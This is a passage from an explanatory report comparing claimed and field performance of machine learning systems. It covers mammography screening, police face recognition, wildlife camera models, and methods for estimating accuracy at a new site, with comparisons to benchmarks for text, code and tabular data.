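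Later evidence suggests the grades themselves held up well. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected sight-threatening disease with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who checked the same patients' photographs.

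### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southern Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

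Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that included two years of follow-up. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include some that the earlier screening missed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
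| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and without raising more false alarms. The cancer detection rate for the whole trial was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, close to the 6.1 and 5.1 in an analysis of the first 80,000 women published in 2023.

The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set out to do, but did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 23 were confined to the milk ducts or lobules, and some of these might never have harmed the patient.

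MASAI tested radiologists and software working together, so there is no seller's sensitivity figure to compare its result with. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software was used mainly to select which ones got a second reading. Screening programmes also take standardised images of similar patients, so distribution shift is less likely than in an emergency department. The trial covered one region, one product, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so a programme that differs in these respects might benefit less.

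### Face recognition by the police

Police face recognition has far lower error rates than medical software, but much of the difference comes from what the police count. London's Metropolitan Police used cameras in public places to compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. The force's *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) covers the year to September 2025, when the system scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts. The force classed ten of those alerts as false.

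| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 / 3.1 million | 0.0003% |
| False alerts per alert | 10 / 2,077 | 0.5% |
| Share of wanted people missed | Unknown | Unknown |

The first rate is tiny partly because almost nobody in the crowd was on the watchlist. The second is also good, and it is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Nobody can calculate the third, because wanted people who walk past without an alert leave no record.

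London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six and could verify only 8 of 42 matches (19%) as correct. The police put the error rate at about one in 1,000 because they divided the mistakes by the number of faces scanned rather than the number of matches.

Testers can count the people a facial recognition system misses only if they know who on the watchlist walked past. For the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, added about 400 volunteers to a watchlist and had them walk past police cameras. At one match threshold, the software recognised 89% of them. It wrongly flagged one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 when it held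 1,000.

A false alert rate of one in 6,000 would produce about 520 false alerts among 3.1 million faces, but the police reported ten. The force uses a stricter threshold, at which Mansfield recorded no false alerts. With this threshold, the system will also miss more people on the watchlist.

In NIST's 2018 tests, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in fewer than 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people. The difference between that rate and an 11% miss rate on a street is not a reliability gap, because the two rates come from different tasks. NIST used mostly good-quality portraits, calculated the rate only from searches for people in the database, and did not require a match to pass a strict threshold. A street system films moving people and has to decide whether to raise an alert at all.

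An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged were Black, but ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and a comparison would need the ethnic make-up of everyone scanned. The evidence is stronger for a different system, which British police use to search custody photographs. In tests that the government published in December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory found that at one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The average false match rate across all searches would therefore depend heavily on the ethnic mix of the people police search for.

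### Counting and identifying wildlife

Ecologists use image recognition to sort footage from camera traps, which film whatever passes. They often need to estimate how many animals live in an area, and a model's test score may be a poor guide to the error in that estimate. Chan, Brookes and colleagues (2025) examined this with chimpanzees in *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models*. The usual method estimates a population from how often animals appear and how far they are from the camera. A chimpanzee that stays to inspect the camera inflates the count, so experts remove such clips by hand.

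The researchers instead trained a model to remove the clips with a reaction. Its mean average precision, which averages precision across thresholds and then across the two classes, was 87.8%. It scored 95.3% on clips without a reaction but only 74.0% on those it was meant to remove. The researchers then used it on 413 videos from a national park in Côte d'Ivoire and estimated the population with two standard formulas.

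| Clips removed | Population, first formula | Population, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,575 | 2,529 |
| By the model | 2,029 | 2,235 |
| By experts | 1,680 | 1,954 |

The model's estimates were 21% and 14% higher than the experts', but it still removed more than half of the inflation. The experts' first estimate also has a wide confidence interval, from 578 to 3,235. Estimates of density, the number of chimpanzees per square kilometre, differed by only about 6%. Multiplying density by area should give the population, so the differences in density and population should be similar. Because they are not, the 21% is a rough guide at best.

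A classifier with a lower score can still produce equally good ecological results. Chan and colleagues cite one for Central African mammals and birds that was right only 77.6% of the time but gave the same results as expert labels for the number of species present, where they lived and when they were active. Evenly spread errors may barely change such results, but a few errors in the clips that most affect a population count can distort it.

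The same mismatch can affect the choice of model. In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues compared four methods for working out where pigeons were looking. The method that located points on the head most accurately had a typical error of 3.6 degrees in head direction, while a method with larger position errors was off by 3.3 degrees. Both were within the 5 degrees the researchers considered acceptable, so a user could have chosen either in this case.

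Identifying species in the field gave mixed results. In *DeepForestVisionV2*, a paper for a 2026 workshop, Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2027) tested a model that sorts camera-trap photographs and videos from African forests into 61 kinds of animal, plus people, vehicles and empty scenes. They first validated it on cropped photographs of animals from cameras that had supplied no training photographs, then ran the whole system on new videos from Uganda. The balanced accuracy in the table averages the accuracies for each kind of animal, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

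| Test | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 86% | 81% |
| Forest interior, 17,899 videos | 89% | 77% |
| Riverbanks, 1,016 videos | 72% | 71% |
| Park edge, 146 videos | 86% | 86% |

In the forest interior, the model's plain accuracy was higher than expected, but its score on the other measure was lower. Plain accuracy rose because common species made up more of the forest videos than of the validation set, which had a cap on pictures of each animal. On riverbanks, both measures fell by at least ten points. Magaldi and colleagues call the validation scores optimistic estimates of performance in the field, partly because the full system must find an animal in the video before it can name it. The videos also came from a project that had supplied much of the training footage, so the model might do worse in a forest in another country.

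At the park edge, the researchers tested whether the system could warn of primates raiding crops without reacting to goats. The previous version, which had no label for goats, raised 11 false alarms and missed three of the 96 primate visits. The new version raised no false alarms but missed five visits. A farmer who loses a harvest to one missed raid might prefer the previous version, although it was only 62% accurate on the same videos.

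## Estimating performance at a site before release

The Emory figures came from two years of live use, but a buyer would rather know a system's accuracy before anyone acts on its alarms. The most dependable test compares the system's answers on the buyer's own pictures with correct labels. For rare targets, this takes more pictures than most sites can collect. Researchers have therefore developed methods that need fewer labels or none, but these work for some kinds of shift and fail for others.

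### How many pictures a local test needs

The test pictures should come from the site's own cameras or scanners, in the order they arrived, including the blurred ones that a seller's test might leave out. The people labelling the pictures should not see the system's output, and the test should use the same threshold the site will use.

The margin of error for sensitivity depends on the number of targets. If the true sensitivity is p and the test contains n targets, the 95% margin of error is about

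d = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 points therefore takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 385 targets. Halving the margin takes four times as many targets. The table shows how many ordinary pictures a site would need to collect to get 385 targets on average.

| Prevalence | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,850 |
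| 1% | 38,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 38.5 million |

The last row matches the weapon detector example in the section on thresholds. A school with 2,000 entries a day would need 19,250 school days, or more than a century, to collect enough data. A small test is a poor substitute, because a system that finds 9 of 10 targets could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

False alarms are easier to measure because target-free pictures are plentiful. If a system's false alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no false alarms in n such pictures would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 pictures. A system that raises no false alarms in 3,000 pictures therefore has a rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If it raises one, the test needs about 4,750 pictures to support the same conclusion. Even a good system, with a rate of 1 in 2,000, would pass the 3,000-picture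 test only 22% of the time.

The school would need a much lower false alarm rate, about 1 in 105,000, for half its alarms to be correct. Confirming that rate would take about 315,000 entries without a false alarm, or about 158 school days. A school could therefore check the false alarm rate within a year, but not the sensitivity.

A site can calculate sensitivity from pictures of known targets in its archive or of staged ones, and specificity from a separate set of ordinary pictures. It can then estimate precision from these two figures and the local prevalence. However, an archive contains only the targets that people found, which may be easier to detect than those they missed, and staged targets must be realistic.

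The formula also assumes that targets are independent, which isn't true of targets in the same picture. In Soliman's test on 21 lung scans, the model missed 69 of 126 nodules, including all ten in one scan. Leaving out that scan would raise the sensitivity from 45% to 49%.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its output. Researchers later compare its answers with the correct ones. Northwell compared an aneurysm detector with radiologists this way.

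According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a silent trial reflects the mix of cases, the workflow, and the variation in how staff take images, all of which stored training data may not capture. It can also expose technical faults, such as scans that never reach the software.

*The silent trial* describes a model that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine flow, in infants. When researchers ran the model on new patients without showing doctors its predictions, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial cases.

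A silent trial can also help a site choose the software's settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British hospital trust first ran its software with the output hidden from radiologists and other doctors. It then used the results to configure the software and prepare the safety documents.

A silent trial still needs enough labelled targets. If the labels come from routine reports, a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed will count as a correct negative. The trial also can't show how people will respond to the output. In Thailand, a silent trial of Google's system would have recorded how many eye photographs it rejected, but not the nurses' frustration or the extra journeys for patients.

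These trials also lack standards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers use inconsistent terms, report their trials differently and have no formal guidance. A buyer who hears that a product did well in a silent trial should therefore ask how many targets the trial included and who labelled them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

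Some methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled pictures. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, so an average confidence of 85% gives an estimated accuracy of 85%. This works only if the model is well calibrated at the new site, and models often become overconfident when the pictures differ from their training data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed counting the pictures above a confidence threshold instead. Let s(x) be the model's confidence in its answer for picture x. The method, Average Thresholded Confidence, has two steps:

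1. On labelled pictures from the original source, choose t so that the share with s(x) above t equals the model's accuracy.
2. At the new site, estimate accuracy as the share of unlabelled pictures with s(x) above t.

One method estimates a model's accuracy at a new site from its confidence on unlabelled pictures. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled pictures. The method chooses a confidence threshold that 900 of those pictures exceed, say 0.7. If 820 of 1,000 pictures at a new hospital score above 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. The pictures above the threshold need not be the ones the model gets right, but the method assumes that the two totals will also match at the new site. In the paper that introduced the method, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

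Another method, from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), measures how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When the researchers plotted agreement on new pictures against agreement on familiar ones, the points often lay on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. A tester can therefore find the line from unlabelled pictures and use it to convert a model's accuracy on familiar pictures into an estimate for the new site.

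The method assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line. The tester can check whether the agreement points lie on a line, but needs labels to confirm that accuracy follows it too. The researchers don't claim that it always does. The method also requires several networks. A hospital usually buys one finished product, so the seller is better placed to use the method.

Garg and colleagues proved that no label-free method can work for every kind of shift. An invented example shows why. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, and X-rays look hazy for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of healthy patients. Half the hazy X-rays then come from patients with pneumonia. A model that reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray is hazy is right 80% of the time.

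At a second hospital, half the X-rays are hazy. If this is because more patients there have pneumonia, and haze is as common as at the first hospital among patients with and without the disease, the model is still right 80% of the time. But if still only half the patients with hazy X-rays and 6% of those with clear ones have pneumonia, the model's accuracy is 72%. The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two.

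*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 datasets, 27 of which contained images, using 1,444 trained models. It used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models by accuracy on the new data, and called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

| New pictures | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of ten |
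|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.973 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women with disease | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had used most often to test them. On the tissue slides, the models ranked highest by the agreement method tended to be the least accurate. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy on familiar slides barely predicts accuracy at a new hospital, since the agreement method works only when the two are linearly related.

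Yu and colleagues think shortcuts explain many of the failures on groups such as the women with disease. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may be very confident that a blond man isn't blond. The methods worked much better on groups without such a shortcut, so they are least dependable for failures caused by shortcuts, which are among the failures a buyer most needs to discover.

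These correlations measure only how well a method ranks models, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether the best model is good enough. Ranking is still useful for choosing between products. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.943 for six chest X-ray models at new hospitals. At that highest value, one neighbouring pair of models was in the wrong order.

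Overall accuracy isn't enough for a rare target either. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests ways to estimate sensitivity and precision without labels. In one test with CIFAR-10, a single confidence threshold for all classes gave an average error of 17.1 points, while a separate threshold for each class reduced it to 8.5. That is still about as large as the sensitivity gap at Emory, so the estimate could miss a gap of that size.

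### Stress tests with altered pictures

A stress test alters labelled pictures to imitate conditions at a new site. The labels stay the same, so the tester can measure the change in accuracy directly. The result is useful only if the alterations resemble the real differences between the original pictures and those at the site.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents an image generator trained on X-rays labelled by scanner and recorded sex. The generator encodes an X-ray, changes one of these attributes and redraws the image, keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. Changing the scanner attribute shows roughly how the chest might have looked on another manufacturer's scanner.

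The researchers trained classifiers on pictures from one scanner or one sex, then tested them on redrawn pictures and on real ones from the other group. They also tried simple alterations, such as changes in brightness and sharpness. The table shows how closely each classifier's change in performance on the altered pictures matched its change on the real ones.

| Simulated change | Correlation, redrawn pictures | Correlation, best simple alteration | Redrawn pictures changed performance in the right direction |
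|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

The 0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Performance fell when classifiers moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, so a method that predicted only this difference could get a high correlation. The rank correlation for the same classifiers (Kendall's tau) was 0.49, which is about what a method would score if it always predicted the direction correctly but ranked the classifiers within each direction at random. The test therefore seems better for detecting that a scanner will reduce performance than for choosing between similar models.

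Tests on the redrawn pictures also underestimated the loss for some mammography scanners. The generator was trained on pictures from the target scanners, so it can't imitate a scanner it has no examples of. Stammel and colleagues don't claim that the method predicts performance under arbitrary new conditions.

Soliman altered CT scans without using a generator, so a hospital could repeat the alterations with its own settings. Sensitivity fell with simulated 5-millimetre slices at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and the choice of threshold is therefore unlikely to explain the loss. But his blurring and added noise only approximate the effects of real scanner settings, which change the image in more complicated ways.

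A tester also has to decide how strong an alteration should be. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human vision. About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. The researchers applied eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, and found the strength at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. Up to that strength, they required a model to be as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. They also required its answers to stay as consistent as they do under the slightest changes, which can be checked without labels.

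None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the failures were tiny, such as one standard network's drop in accuracy from 99.5% to 99.1% with added noise. The rule is also very strict, because even if a model lost no accuracy, the test would usually fail to show this with 95% confidence. The size of the loss is more useful than whether a model passed, and for one model under altered contrast it was about 8 points. The experiment covers only one simple task, and its alterations don't include new angles or unfamiliar objects.

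### Separating familiar cases from unfamiliar ones

A model may do worse at a new hospital because some patients there are unlike those it was trained on, or because of a fault that also affects patients similar to them. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose measuring performance separately on similar and dissimilar patients. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, on data like the model's training data. The worse it reconstructs a new patient's record, the less that patient resembles the training patients.

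Their case study used patient records instead of images. A simple statistical model predicted deaths within 30 days of a heart valve procedure at five Dutch hospitals, with each hospital treated in turn as the new site. Errors were larger for unfamiliar patients at all five. At one hospital, they rose sharply only among the least familiar tenth of patients. The researchers suggest that a hospital could still use such a model if it withheld predictions for patients like these, though abstention becomes less reliable after a shift in the data.

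The difference may exaggerate the model's weakness. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. If 3% of patients die and the model gives everyone a 3% risk, its score is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.03. If 10% die and it gives everyone a 10% risk, its score is 0.09. The two forecasts are equally well calibrated, but the second looks three times as bad. The model's errors may have been larger for unfamiliar patients partly because those patients were more likely to die.

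If the method were applied to images, an autoencoder might reconstruct an X-ray badly because of an unusual border that doesn't affect the diagnosis, or reconstruct it well except for a tiny nodule that does. Splitting the cases also leaves fewer targets in each group, so a site that wanted a 3-point margin for both groups would need about 385 targets in each.

### Saliency maps as warnings

Some products display a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. A doctor might hope to spot a mistake by seeing that the model relied on the wrong place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether this works in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two models trained on X-rays from the NIH. They examined 303,768 decisions per model at the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

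Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were wrong, so a useful warning would have helped a great deal. The researchers calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest area / share of the picture that the chest area covers

A value of 1 means the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01. When its maps were concentrated on the chest, one model made slightly more errors at the NIH and fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi.

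The maps were not useful as warnings because wrong findings usually looked as plausible as correct ones. A shadow that the model mistakes for pneumonia is in the chest, as real pneumonia is. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one way of summarising the maps and didn't study how radiologists use them, so the maps might still help radiologists in some other way.

Model confidence was a better indicator of errors, though a modest one. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one model's positive findings reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%.

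The most serious failure came from thresholds. At Stanford, the same model's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, finding about one of 121 cases. Its AUC for oedema was still 0.83, so it ranked the X-rays fairly well, but the threshold chosen at the NIH was far too high for Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labelled cases to reset the thresholds before use. The site then needs other labelled cases to measure the result, because a threshold tends to perform better on the sample used to choose it than on later patients.

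## How the gap compares with that of other machine learning applications

A threshold chosen at one hospital can also fail at another when the software reads patient records instead of X-rays. One widely used program predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Four US health systems would have needed alert thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on its 100-point scale to get the same sensitivity from it. In studies of the same design, image recognition models do not consistently lose more performance than models that work with text, code or records. Results usually vary more within each kind of data than between kinds.

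### Why raw drops cannot be ranked

Studies report performance on different measures, and even comparisons on the same measure can be misleading. A three-point drop in accuracy from 98% to 95% means two and a half times as many mistakes, while the same drop from 60% to 57% means only 7.5% more.

The measured gap also depends on the baseline, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain in *WILDS*, a collection of ten tasks with shifts that occur in practice. In one task, a model trained on photographs of European fields is tested on finding the heads of wheat plants in photographs of North American fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out. If the North American fields are harder, comparing the model's European and North American scores exaggerates the effect of the shift, because a model trained in North America would also do worse on those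 fields. A fairer baseline is the score of a model trained on some North American photographs and tested on the same fields.

There is no common scale for the severity of a shift. ObjectNet tested models on photos of chairs lying on their sides, while a text study might replace encyclopaedia articles with newspaper articles, and there is no obvious way to decide which change is larger.

Researchers also tend to report the shifts that reduce performance. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out several where performance held up. The omitted tasks included recognising objects seen from cars in different places, judging the sentiment of reviews over time, and using records of police stops to predict who was carrying a weapon. The average drop in such a collection therefore overstates the usual drop, both for images and for other applications.

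### Rebuilt test sets

Studies that rebuild a benchmark by its original method are easier to compare, because they keep the intended shift small. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues rebuilt the test set for SQuAD, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. In SQuAD, a model reads a passage and answers questions by picking out words from it.

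The usual score, F1, measures how well the model's words overlap with a reference answer. If P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that the model gave, then

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the reference is "baseball" and the model answers "full baseball team", P is 1/3, R is 1 and F1 is 50%.

The researchers drew 48 new articles from the same list of Wikipedia pages as the original test and hired workers to write questions under nearly the same conditions. Across more than 100 models, scores on the new test differed from those on the original by an average of only 1.5 points. The best model fell from 95.1 to 92.3. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each test themselves, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.4, so the new questions were probably slightly harder, or their reference answers slightly less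 consistent.

A further worry with language models is that they may have already trained on the test questions, because their training text comes from much of the web. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* using GSM8k, a public set of word problems for schoolchildren. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model and kept the new set private.

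They then checked that the new problems were no harder:

- Given four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models that predated GSM8k, and so could not have memorised it, did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, but the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text also tended to lose more, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. The relationship was moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Models that may have memorised part of GSM8k could still solve problems they had not seen. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

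The table puts these results beside those for images.

| Benchmark | Task | Change on the rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as first measured | Classify pictures | Average drop of 11.7 points |
| ImageNet, corrected for biased selection | Classify pictures | Average drop of 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify tiny pictures | Drops of about 3 to 15 points |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a passage | Average difference of 1.5 points |
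| GSM8k | Solve school maths problems | From almost no drop to 8 points |

The uncorrected drops in accuracy were much larger for image models than for language models. If Engstrom and colleagues' correction is right, though, about eight points of the ImageNet drop came from unintentionally choosing less clear pictures for the new test set, and the rest is within the range for language models. Some drops on CIFAR-10 are still above that range, although the best model lost only 2.9 points.

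The causes may also differ, since memorised test questions probably explain part of the GSM8k drop. Removing those questions from the training data would not address an image model's failure to recognise badly lit objects.

The maths results cover models available by July 2024, and the best of these already scored above 95% on GSM8k. A drop is hard to detect when the leading models score this close to the maximum, so these results provide little evidence about language models on harder tasks.

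### Planned shifts in images, text and code

*WILDS* includes six image tasks, two text tasks, one code task and one molecule task. Koh and colleagues trained a standard model for each and measured how much its score dropped on the shifted data. The final column gives the drop as a fraction of the starting score, which makes the tasks roughly comparable.

| Task and shift | Data | Baseline score | Shifted score | Drop | Share of score lost |
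|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | Text | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 39% |
| Animal species, new cameras | Photographs | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 34% |
| Land use, later years and worst region | Satellite images | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 34% |
| Sentiment of reviews, low-scoring users | Text | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 | 25% |
| Household wealth, new countries | Satellite images | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
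| Genetic changes in cells, new batches | Microscope images | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 25% |
| Tumours, new hospital | Tissue slides | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 25% |
| Wheat heads, new places and times | Photographs | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | 22% |
| Properties of molecules, new structures | Molecular graphs | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | 21% |
| Code completion, new projects | Code | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | 10% |

(The wealth task uses a correlation, here multiplied by 100. The others use accuracy or related measures.)

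Image tasks are in the middle of the table, with a text task above them and code below. The collection therefore does not support the idea that the gap is generally worse for images, but the order depends partly on the baselines.

Both text tasks compare average performance with performance for a group the model handles poorly, which creates a gap even if the data doesn't change. If a model were right 72% of the time for every reviewer, and each had written 50 test reviews, its accuracy would by chance be 64% or less for about a tenth of reviewers. Chance could therefore explain some of the 18-point drop for reviews. The 36-point drop for toxic comments is harder to explain by chance, since it involves whole demographic groups instead of single users.

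The wildlife and code tasks are a better match, because both compare familiar sources with unfamiliar ones drawn at random from the same collection. The wildlife model's score fell by about a third on new cameras, while the code model's fell by a tenth on new software projects. But the code model had far more variety to learn from, because its dataset covers 8,421 projects and the wildlife dataset covers only 323 cameras. The wildlife measure also gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and a model may have seen few examples of a rare species. The larger drop therefore may not mean that photographs vary more than code does.

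Koh and colleagues tried three training methods intended to make models more robust, but these helped substantially on only one task, detecting toxic comments, where the best method raised the score for the worst group from 56% to 70%. On the image tasks, the largest improvement was less than two points. The models tested were standard ones from 2021 or earlier and much smaller than today's, so the sizes of the drops are dated.

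### People, models and unfamiliar text

Image recognition can look unusually fragile because people easily recognize what is in pictures that models get wrong. Miller, Krauth and colleagues found a similar contrast between people and models in reading. Besides the new Wikipedia test, they built three more SQuAD tests from other kinds of writing, using the same procedure each time so that little changed except the source of the text.

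| Source of the passages | Average drop, all models | Drop, BERT | Drop, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 points | 2.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 points | 11.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 points | 11.9 points | 3.0 points |

(BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018.)

People's accuracy fell little on any of the tests, just as it barely changed between the original and rebuilt ImageNet pictures. The models lost much more accuracy on informal writing than on newspaper articles. The researchers examined answer types, sentence structure and the reasoning that the questions required, but none of these explained much of the drop.

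As in the image experiments, the new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the original scores, with an R² between 0.89 and 0.97, and better models usually lost less. A model trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD-only model on the Reddit and Amazon tests, but many other models with extra training data stayed close to the line. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how today's language models would perform on the same passages.

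Speech recognition shows comparable differences in accuracy between groups of speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A difference remained when speakers from both groups said the same phrases, so the mistakes came from how words sounded as well as which words speakers chose. The study compared groups of speakers, not a seller's claim with the product's performance in use, so it is more like the tests of household photographs from different regions than the clot detector study at Emory.

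### Tables of records

Many machine learning models use tables rather than images or text, with each row representing a person and each column a fact such as age or income. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks of this kind. The accompanying table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned standard model lost when it moved from the groups in its training data to a new one.

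| What the model predicts | What differs in the new group | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 points |
| Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 points |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 points |
| Low degree completion at a college | Type of institution | 11.2 points |
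| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 points |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 points |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | 5.9 points |
| High lead levels in a child's blood | Poverty level | 5.1 points |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 points |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 4.4 points |
| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance type | 3.4 points |
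| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 points |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 points |
| Unemployment | Education | 1.3 points |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region | 1.3 points |

The median drop across Gardner and colleagues' tabular tasks is 5.1 points. The two image tasks in *WILDS* that use plain average accuracy lost more, at 9.9 and 22.9 points, but the tabular loan prediction task lost about as much as the tumour model, and the student prediction task lost more. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant drop and chose them to cover a wide range of drop sizes, so their median is a poor estimate for tabular tasks in general. They also measured each drop against the model's score on its original groups, so some of the drop may come from harder cases in the new group.

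Much of the variation in accuracy tracked changes in the mix of answers. Such a change can affect a model's accuracy even if the model handles each case as before, as with the wildlife camera moved from deer to foxes. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on the original groups and the change in the mix of answers together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new groups.

### Claimed and measured performance in hospitals

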